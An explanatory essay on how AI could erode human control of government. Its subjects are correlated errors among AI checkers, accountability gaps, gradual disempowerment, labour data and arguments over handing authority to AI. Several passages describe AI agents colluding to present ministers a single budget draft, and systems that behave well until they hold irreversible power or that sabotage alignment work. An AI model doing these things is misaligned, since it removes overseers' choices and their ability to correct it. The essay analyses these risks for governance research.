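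| Number of checkers | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss it, if they stand or fall together in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.0% |

Using ten checkers instead of five hardly helps, because no number of them can bring the figure below 6%. Adding one checker of a different kind helps much more. If human inspectors also missed 30% of faults, but independently of the machines, adding them to the five systems would cut the figure from 6.2% to 1.9%. Mixed groups of people and AI models did best at medical diagnosis for the same reason.

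Real models do share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

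These percentages matter because two checkers that give the same wrong answer seem to confirm each other, whereas different wrong answers would warn people that something is amiss. The percentages can't be used in the example above, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong.

Buying from different companies helps less than one might expect. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some of the agreement among accurate models could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. If the pattern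 is real, though, AI checkers will become less independent as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models. If a government used an older, trusted system to check a newer one, the older system could therefore reject correct answers.

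In a simulated job market, 20 firms each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any careful employer would have rejected. But a citizen wrongly refused by one agency's system would face a similar problem, because appealing to another agency's system may do little more than repeat the first decision.

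### Who answers for what a group does

To remove the people responsible for a bad decision, a society has to know who they are. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that this can become impossible when people and AI systems act together. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the members of a group:

1. Only members who helped to cause the outcome bear any responsibility.
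2. A member's share is no larger than the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one member has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI system, such as a loop in which a trader reacts to two trading programs and they react to the trader. In the theorem, an AI system's autonomy is the product of two fractions: the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's.

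Let a be the lowest autonomy of any AI system in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the loop has some outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 - a. With n members, their shares of responsibility can then add up to at most n(1 - a). If a is greater than 1 - 1/n, this maximum is less than 1, so some responsibility belongs to nobody.

For a loop of three, the autonomy threshold is about 0.67. In the example of a trading firm, the lowest autonomy is 0.621, so the maximum assignable responsibility is 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, enough to cover the total of 1. If autonomy rose to 0.70, the maximum would fall to 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility could not be assigned to anyone. Audits and oversight boards would not help unless they also made the systems less autonomous.

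The theorem does not apply when AI systems pass their work to people and don't react to the response within the same round of decisions. Drexler's parliament could work this way, with fixed systems that draft and criticise plans before people choose. The societies of agents that Evans and colleagues describe would not, because they would contain many feedback loops.

Several of the theorem's assumptions are doubtful, which limits what it shows. Governments and courts often ignore the second condition. An employer may have to pay for harm an employee caused even if the employer could not have foreseen it, and courts can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for all of the harm they caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the rule about several wrongdoers as a precedent for shared accountability. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole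 caused the outcome.

The limit on foresight also looks too strict. Members who can't predict what an AI system will do may still know the usual odds, even if they can't improve much on them. If the trading loop loses money on nine days out of ten, every trader can foresee a loss with 90% probability, however unpredictable the programs are. Under the theorem, that figure would fall to zero if the programs were fully autonomous.

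Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. This is true only if the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. The threshold doesn't guarantee that, because it only sets an upper limit on those chances. Three members with a 0.2 chance each, for example, would total only 0.6. The tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups confirm that the model is internally consistent, but they use no data from real organisations.

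When people and AI systems act as a group, it is hard to blame individuals according to what each could foresee, but accountability is still possible. A government can avoid the problem by deciding in advance who will answer for a system, as Albania did when a decree made its prime minister responsible for the AI "minister" Diella. Voters then have someone to remove, though that person may not be able to control the system.

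### Markets, bargains and rival superintelligences

Drexler's scheme also depends on what companies choose to build. An agent that can pursue a broad goal on its own is often more useful than a set of services that someone has to coordinate, so companies may build agents even if services are safer. When an audience member raised a similar point in 2018, Drexler answered that agents were fine, and that the question was what kind of agent to build and how broad its scope should be. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent, but its task is limited to reaching a particular destination.

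Drexler also doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything, because no single reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots. Developers have since found, however, that training a model to predict text gives it considerable skill in both chemistry and Greek, and they now use the same few general models for many kinds of work. A company can still give such a model a narrow task, because broad skill doesn't require broad goals. But when millions of agents are copies of a few models, they lack the variety that Drexler's checks depend on.

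Drexler thought that even with AI services available, someone would probably build a general, self-directed agent unless others actively prevented it, and that no clear line separated safe services from unsafe agents. He hoped that people would by then have superintelligent services to help them contain such an agent. This requires the services to come first and their owners to use them for defence. Drexler also warned that the same services could help people with bad intentions, or offer harmful products so appealing that people would welcome them.

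Agents could also bargain among themselves and leave people out. Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion suit systems that answer a question and keep no memory of it. They are much harder to impose on agents that remember past dealings and control money, data or computing power, because these agents have something to trade. For example, the AI systems of a finance ministry and a health ministry might settle the budget between them and show ministers a single draft. Both systems would have served their own ministries without lying, but the ministers would no longer have competing proposals to choose from.

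Rivalry between strong parties does not reliably protect a weak one. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, yet between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves. By contrast, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, partly because none of them wanted another to control it, and the guarantee held until Germany invaded in 1914. People would be in Belgium's position only if the AI systems, or their owners, gained more from leaving human government in place than from dividing up its powers.

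Several superintelligences could even leave people with less say than one would. A single superintelligence might prevent anyone from creating a rival, enforce a few fixed limits, and let people run their own affairs within them at their own pace. If several competed, the economy would change at the machines' speed, and a country that waited for its citizens to decide could fall behind.

This is a serious objection to the idea that having many systems is enough to keep people in charge. But people under a single guardian would not fully govern either, because they could not remove it or change its limits. With several competing systems, people might keep the legal right to remove them or change their limits, but they would have to give up more each time they used it.

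## Losing influence without a takeover: gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence while keeping every legal right they have now, and without any AI system trying to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions could slowly stop serving people even if nobody intends it.

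The argument depends on a distinction between explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They have implicit control because institutions need them. A government that depends on educated workers has a reason to build schools even if nobody campaigns for them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it missing.

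### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, people exercise explicit control by boycotting companies, striking or refusing to work in certain industries. They also have implicit control because most people earn their money by working, so firms have to make what working people want. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and because the customer has earned the money. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP.

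Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI might be able to do the new tasks too. A strike would then have little effect, because the employer could carry on without the strikers. An industry that most people considered harmful could still get competent work from AI, and customers without wages would have less money to withhold in a boycott. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not prove that workers were safe.

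In the mild version of this outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people could live comfortably on investments or state payments while a growing part of the economy serves AI operations that mean nothing to them. In the severe version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

Culture here means beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. People shape it explicitly by creating and criticising works, moderating what others post and deciding what schools teach. They also control it implicitly, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A group that adopted a ruinous idea tended to lose out to other groups, which limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of the material in circulation, an idea could spread because it suits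 them, regardless of its effect on people.

An early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and those posts entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but its behaviour persisted partly because models reproduce it easily.

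AI could also find addictive content and persuasive ideologies faster than people learn to resist them, though human culture might still appear to thrive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries around them.

Citizens control the state explicitly through elections and public consultations, and implicitly because it needs their taxes, their work as officials and soldiers, and their willingness to obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out orders. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd stopped shooting at demonstrators and joined them, and the tsar abdicated three days later.

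A state that relied on AI could tax AI companies, predict unrest and use weapons that didn't depend on soldiers following orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly depend on AI systems to draft legislation and even to explain what existing law means. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve, so citizens might not notice that they had less influence.

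### How a loss in one area spreads

Companies can use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion, and the state can influence public opinion too. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. People may therefore be unable to rely on the state to protect their economic position, or on public opinion to restrain the state.

Suppose a country's largest firms replace most of their staff with AI. They then have more profit to spend on lobbying, and the unions that might oppose them have fewer members. The firms also own or sponsor many of the places where people discuss automation. Voters come to see resisting it as backward and elect politicians who loosen the rules, which lets the firms replace more staff.

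Some remedies would only move the problem from the economy or culture to the government. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Letting the government regulate AI-made culture would help it shape the opinions of the voters who hold it to account.

The links between the three areas could also help people. Voters who still have money and trustworthy information can restrain firms, as they eventually restrained tobacco companies. Kulveit and colleagues do not show which effect would be stronger. That probably depends on whether people act before they have lost much influence in all three areas.

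### A state that no longer needs its workers

An invented example shows how automation could change citizens' bargaining power. A state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 70 of them from taxes on work. After automation it collects 200, but only 10 come from taxes on work. Citizens want a programme that costs 15 units a year, and threaten to stop working for a year if the state refuses. The strike would cost the state 70 units in taxes on work before automation but only 10 afterwards, which is less than a year of the programme.

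| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Revenue from taxes on work | 70 | 10 |
| Revenue left if everyone stops working | 30 | 190 |
| Cost of the programme as a share of revenue | 15% | 7.5% |
| Risk of a strike at which giving in pays | Above 21% | None |

Before automation, a state that cared only about its revenue would fund the programme if it put the risk of a strike above 15/70, or about 21%. After automation, the state could afford the programme more easily, but its citizens could no longer make it pay by threatening to strike, because even a certain strike would cost it only 10 units, less than the programme.

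The state would also have less reason to invest in its people. If spending 2 units a year on schools raised earnings by 5%, it would bring in an extra 3.5 units of tax before automation and 0.5 after.

The bargaining power would pass to whoever supplied the other 190 units. If one AI company paid half of that, its threat to move abroad would put 95 units at risk, more than all the workers together could threaten. If the state owned the AI systems, nobody outside the state would have this kind of leverage. The example leaves out elections, though. A government that would lose office by refusing a demand has a reason to agree to it, wherever its money comes from.

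Countries that live on oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest real test of gradual disempowerment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that rentier states neglect their people and predicts that governments that live on AI revenue will do the same. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both states give citizens free health care and employ many of them, but their citizens lack the power to choose or dismiss their rulers.

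Kuwait is an even closer match, because it gets most of its revenue from oil and foreigners do most of the work. Kuwaitis had elected a parliament, with interruptions, since 1963. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis remained well off by world standards, so this looks much more like relative than absolute disempowerment.

But some resource-rich countries are exceptions. Norway was a democracy long before it found a major oil field in 1969, and it still relies heavily on taxing its people's work. Botswana is harder to explain under the theory. It was very poor at independence in 1966, and diamonds soon became its main export and a large source of government revenue. It has held competitive elections ever since, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years.

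Alaska has no state income tax and pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. When the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, residents had no income tax payments to withhold in protest, but they could still vote. At the next election they chose a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, though he mostly failed to get it through the legislature.

Broader comparisons disagree about whether resource wealth makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil or minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Both findings could be true if oil does more to keep existing autocrats in power than to turn democracies into autocracies. That would be encouraging,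 because many of the countries that stand to earn AI revenue are established democracies.

However, even oil states have needed workers and soldiers. In 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and shut down most of the country's output. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the shah's last government fell the same day. If the oil fields and the army had been automated, there would have been no oil strike, and the army might have kept defending the government. No state has yet been able to do without its people's taxes, labour and soldiers all at once, so the exceptions are reassuring only about the loss of taxes.

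### Why correct objectives might not be enough

In the off-switch game, a machine with the right objective leaves people better off. But gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, because owners compete with each other.

Suppose each of ten firms has a human manager who must approve important decisions. A firm that drops this requirement decides faster, and its owner gains 3 units. But each time a firm drops it, people as a group lose some of their influence over the economy, and each of the ten owners loses 1 unit as a result. An owner who drops the requirement is therefore 3 - 1 = 2 units better off, whatever the others do. If all ten drop it, each ends up with 3 - 10 = -7 units.

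An honest AI adviser would explain all this to its owner and still recommend dropping the manager, unless the ten firms could make an agreement they would all keep. Without one, an owner who kept the manager would lose business to the other nine firms.

The early stages would feel like success. *Gradual disempowerment*, a page by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes politicians who win elections with AI advisers and a financial firm whose AI beats human traders. Their competitors copy them. Later, when a board overrules its AI systems, the company's share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. Officials find they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

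*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that gradual disempowerment could start before AI replaces anyone. People would first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which could win by working faster even if their work reflected human values less well.

Corrigibility would help with this problem but wouldn't solve it, although a commenter on Mowshowitz's review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that it would. A firm with corrigible systems could bring its manager back at any time, but it would still lose 2 units by doing so. The systems would also obey the firm, not the public.

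### Whether people would see it coming

The most detailed criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that AI could leave most people with little power, but doubts that everyone would lose power if developers had solved alignment. National leaders and the heads of AI companies would have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish another for breaking an agreement. Governments could also regulate the companies, and in the example of the ten firms, a law requiring human managers would be enough.

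However, a warning does not produce an agreement. Parties that all want to avoid the outcome may still disagree about who should give up what. The threat of punishment also works only if no country can break the agreement and get so far ahead that it no longer fears the others.

People might not want the truth either. Trying to build the best version of the argument, Davidson imagines that most people would choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and would adopt beliefs that justify giving up control. For example, someone who profits from handing decisions to AI has a motive to believe the distant future doesn't matter.

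Davidson's point about coordination is strongest for the people at the top, since a few dozen leaders might well manage to protect their own positions. The point is much less reassuring for everyone else, because those leaders would no longer need them.

### Ownership, votes and rights

People could lose their wages and still own property. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Aligned AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Competition would not force anyone to let AI systems own property, because an owner can let a system make money without supervision and still keep the profits.

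On this view, a small number of people will probably hold most of the power. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats stayed rich, and most hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999. Their history is evidence of relative decline over generations, and they lost power to other people rather than to AI.

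Votes could also survive as a formality, like the British monarch's power to refuse assent to a law, which no monarch has used since 1708. But the monarchs lost their power partly through force, not just by becoming less useful. Parliament's side executed one king in 1649 and drove another out in 1688.

Property and voting rights also depend on courts and police to enforce them. Someone with a job can lose their savings and still earn a living, but someone who lives on investments or state payments could lose everything through one change in the law. People would therefore rely more on the state at a time when it had less need for them.

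Whether people have rights depends on moral beliefs, laws and political organisation, as well as on whether they are needed. Pensioners vote and receive public money, and the law protects people who are too ill to work. Being needed doesn't guarantee rights either, since American slaveholders depended on enslaved people for their wealth and gave them none.

One reply is that people who can't work today live among workers, whose labor gives them leverage and who have personal reasons to defend those who can't work. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who draw pensions. If nobody's work were needed, no group would have both the leverage and the personal reasons. Existing rights might survive anyway, but nobody has seen rights last for generations in a society that had no economic use for its people.

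### Whether there would be time to correct it

A slow loss of influence should be easier to reverse than a sudden takeover. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have AI to help them solve it, so work on it can wait. He also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for years. Millions of them would be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

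*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. It adds that depending on AI need not lead to this. A country that relied on AI for its tax system could still recover if its elections worked and it had other systems or trained staff to turn to.

The skills people would need to take work back from AI could disappear early. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, and firms to stop offering that training, before AI can do the jobs. A government that wanted its human tax inspectors back might then find that nobody had learned the work for ten years.

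*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because people who lose their jobs early on could still vote to slow that progress. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the countries where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies. They see limits on AI's role mostly as a way to delay this loss of influence, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

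Gradual disempowerment would happen slowly, which is a good reason to worry about it less than about an equally severe takeover. But the slow pace is a weaker reason to postpone work on it, because acting is easiest while employers and governments still need people.

### What the labour market shows so far

If the argument is right, one early sign should be falling demand for human work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its 2005–19 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) shows about 31.9 million actual jobs against an expected 33.4 million, a gap of about 4.5%. The researchers found that employers were failing to hire workers rather than laying them off.

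In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its recent average. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole. This fits the prediction that people will lose the chance to build skills.

The gap does not show that AI removed 1.5 million jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it, and the pre-pandemic trend might not have continued anyway. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, similarly concludes that research on graduates strengthens the case that AI plays a role but does not rule out the slump in technology hiring as a cause.

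The American economy as a whole did not employ fewer people either. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, but other employment grew by 4.4 million, for a net gain of 3.7 million jobs.

Employers give a more positive account. Strada Institute's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% reported more entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reported less, according to Kentucky Chamber Bottom Line's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These percentages are shares of employers, not jobs, so deep cuts at a few large firms could outweigh slight increases at many small ones.

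Workers' loss of bargaining power may show up in pay before it shows up in employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no detectable effect on employment. The drop was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Some of this could reflect the end of unusually fast pay rises for low-paid workers after the pandemic.

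Workers' share of U.S. income has also fallen to a record low, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. But it was already mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards, so at least two-thirds of the decline came before today's AI. The economist Gregory Daco also thinks the productivity gains behind recent profits largely predate the AI boom, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

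The long decline in labour's share also complicates the argument, because Americans' political rights did not shrink with it. The share fell by more than 13 percentage points on the official series for businesses, although Kulveit and colleagues, using a different measure, describe labour's share of US GDP as stable at around 60% for over a century. Early in the decline, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave millions of Black Southerners an effective vote. A moderate loss of economic weight does not automatically bring a loss of political rights, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if labour's share fell towards zero.

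None of these figures measures who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. A country with full employment could still do badly on all three measures.

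## Whether people should hand over government: Scott Alexander's case and the replies

Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of human influence as something to prevent. Some people who work on AI think humans should deliberately give final authority to an AI system, provided it is good enough. Their case can start from the state's functions of keeping order, settling disputes and getting people to cooperate on things such as flood defences, which few would pay for alone. If these are services like banking, people have no more reason to insist on human officials than on human bank clerks once machines do the work better.

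This argument is strong wherever human government works badly. People whose judges take bribes gain nothing from those judges being human. But a state also decides which services to provide, and it makes people who disagree pay for them. People who dislike a court still have to obey it and can't switch to another as they could with a bank. So the argument is stronger for automating a court's work than for giving up the choice of what the court enforces.

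Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended handover in the October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. The essay describes several versions of handover, and Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours the fifth, called "God". In this version, people build a godlike AI and become convinced that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

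People would keep only the authority the AI chose to leave them. An AI that cared about people and saw how much they valued governing themselves could restore their parliaments the next day. But the parliaments would govern by its permission, and people could not enforce the arrangement if the AI later ended it.

### How much authority a handover gives away

Most handovers would be much smaller than this. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could ruin them if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when they let AI systems act alone, or when a human formally approves each step but just does whatever the AI recommends.

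People can hand over trust to AI without handing over decisions, or the reverse. If an AI system writes the software for a power grid and engineers decide what the software should do, the country has handed over few decisions, but it is trusting the system not to leave a hidden fault that could cause a blackout. A city that lets an AI system rule on parking fines has handed over decisions but very little trust.

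The discussion of *Types of Handoff to AIs* includes the objection that trust of this kind is ordinary. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed it over to them, because the employees have strong reasons not to destroy it. This is a fair point about companies, but it applies to AI only if the systems also have such reasons and would find it as hard as employees do to act together.

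*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a far larger handover, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood argues that refusing to defer becomes less competitive as AI improves, and that people eventually cannot control the systems anyway. It recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

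*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines a more cautious arrangement, in which a system more capable than any human institution gets authority over one area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions govern everything else. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate at set intervals.

| Arrangement | What the AI decides | What people keep |
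|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delegation | How to do a particular task | Goals, offices and the power to discard the work |
| Approval in name only | In practice, whatever it recommends | Offices and a right of refusal they seldom use |
| Authority over one area | Most questions within that area | Everything outside it, and the power to end the mandate |
| Deference on strategy | How to develop AI and manage its risks | Perhaps the broad goals, but little part in pursuing them |
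| "God" | Everything, including the goals | Whatever the AI leaves them |

Some scholars doubt that the last of these is possible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, traces the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. Farrell and Shalizi deny that artificial general intelligence offers the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, nobody will face Alexander's choice, but governments will still have to decide about the smaller handovers, and some are already doing so.

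### How anyone could know that the AI was aligned

Alexander recommends that people hand over power only once they have determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever do that. It is also unclear whose satisfaction counts. The staff of one company might be convinced long before a parliament was, and a parliament long before the public.

Testing can provide some evidence. Suppose testers give a system 10,000 independent chances to misuse power, and it takes none of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate of misuse could still be as high as 0.03%. If it met a million such chances a year in office, it might misuse its power 300 times.

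More tests would lower that figure, but they can't reproduce the situation that matters most, in which the system holds power that nobody can take back. A system like the Schemers in Cotra's story of the heir could behave well until it had that power.

Looking inside the system would be more convincing, but according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, current methods pick out individual features of a model and do not explain its decisions. People could also ask AI systems to check other AI systems. Redwood Research recommends deferring early, which may appeal partly because people can probably check a modest system better than a superintelligent one. That system would then have to align its successor, which would align the next. If each step works 99% of the time and nobody repairs the failures, alignment has about a 90% chance of surviving ten steps (0.99¹⁰) and about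 a 61% chance of surviving 50.

None of this refutes Alexander, because his recommendation never applies if nobody can meet its condition. The danger in practice is that people will accept weaker evidence than his argument needs. A company that expects a rival to hand over control soon has a strong motive to accept weak evidence so that it can do so first.

### Consent and self-government

Teslo's main objection is that most of humanity has not consented to permanent rule by a superintelligent AI, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under it. This objection would stand even if the AI were aligned. She is replying to an employee of a leading AI company who, by her account, expected such an AI to rule permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no way to stop superintelligence and thought AI rule much better than extinction.

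Consent is a difficult standard, since few people have explicitly agreed to the governments they already have. Voters in a democracy can at least remove their government, and a permanent handover would take that power away from everyone, including people who voted against the handover. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports that a handover could also stop later generations from making their own choices. Even a unanimous referendum would not solve this problem, because almost all the voters would be dead within a century.

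Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can usually amend them. Germany's Basic Law bars amendments to a few principles, including democracy. This restricts later voters in order to protect their ability to govern themselves, which a permanent handover would take away.

A supporter of handover could answer that each person would give up very little power. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. An AI that asked every citizen about every important question and took the answers seriously might respond to each citizen far more than a president does.

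That would make government listen better. But an AI ruler that consults people out of kindness can stop whenever it likes, whereas voters can dismiss a president who stops listening. Self-government also involves people arguing with each other, changing their minds and living with their mistakes, as well as having their preferences met. If an AI predicted how their arguments would end and acted on the prediction, they would have no reason to argue.

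Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside AI companies. Her essay draws on conversations in San Francisco, where she had moved three weeks earlier, so the estimate is better evidence that the view is common in those circles than of the exact percentage. "Support" may also include people like the employee she describes, who expects a handover and fears the alternative but does not want it.

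A smaller group would accept the end of humanity. Teslo quotes Ginevra Lily Davis, whose essay *The Silicon Man* calls humans "an intermediary step" towards their successors. Teslo also quotes Elon Musk, who has used the similar phrase "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a simple program that starts a more powerful one). Teslo does not think this position is popular. It also differs from Alexander's claim, since a future can be full of impressive minds that have no right to replace the people alive now.

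### What polls show

The most direct evidence of what Americans think comes from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which surveyed slightly more than 2,000 adults. It asked about futures that AI companies would count as successes, not about disasters. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarises the answers:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
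| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Whether superintelligent AI agents should exist | 45% want none |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would press it |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| A world without work | 65% oppose it, 20% welcome it and 15% are unsure |

These are Teslo's paraphrases of the questions, and small changes in wording could affect the answers a lot. "A world run by superintelligent AI" might make people think of a dictator or a very good civil service. With about 2,000 respondents, sampling error is only around two percentage points, so not knowing what people had in mind is a bigger problem than the sample size.

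If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents rejected a world run by superintelligent AI systems but did not oppose their existence. These respondents may be happy to use a superintelligence as long as it isn't in charge.

Other polls are mostly about the speed of AI development or about building superintelligence. In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In another survey, the share was half of voters (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Over half of voters in a further poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Someone could hold any of these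 views and still trust a slowly developed AI to govern, so these polls are weaker evidence of attitudes to handover than the Blue Rose results.

The Blue Rose poll weakens any claim that the public has consented, at least in the United States. It can't show that people would refuse an AI with a long record of governing well, because nobody has seen one. It also didn't ask people to choose between AI rule and the risks of the alternatives, the choice the employee in Teslo's essay thought he faced.

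### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether greater knowledge can justify authority, and Joseph Raz thought it sometimes can. On his "service conception", an authority is justified if obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. For example, patients who want to recover already have a reason to take the right dose of a drug. They are more likely to get the dose right by following a pharmacist than by guessing, so they have good reason to do what the pharmacist says.

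A superhuman ruler seems to pass this test easily. People have reasons to avoid epidemics, floods and recessions, and they might avoid many more of them by obeying a superintelligence. They would not need to understand its reasoning, because the service conception requires only that they can judge its record.

But Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Most people would not let an expert choose their spouse, even if the expert's matches lasted longer. If choosing a country's goals is one of these matters, Raz's theory gives an AI authority over means and leaves the goals to people. The theory doesn't establish that it is, but the 68% who want humans making all major decisions seem to think so.

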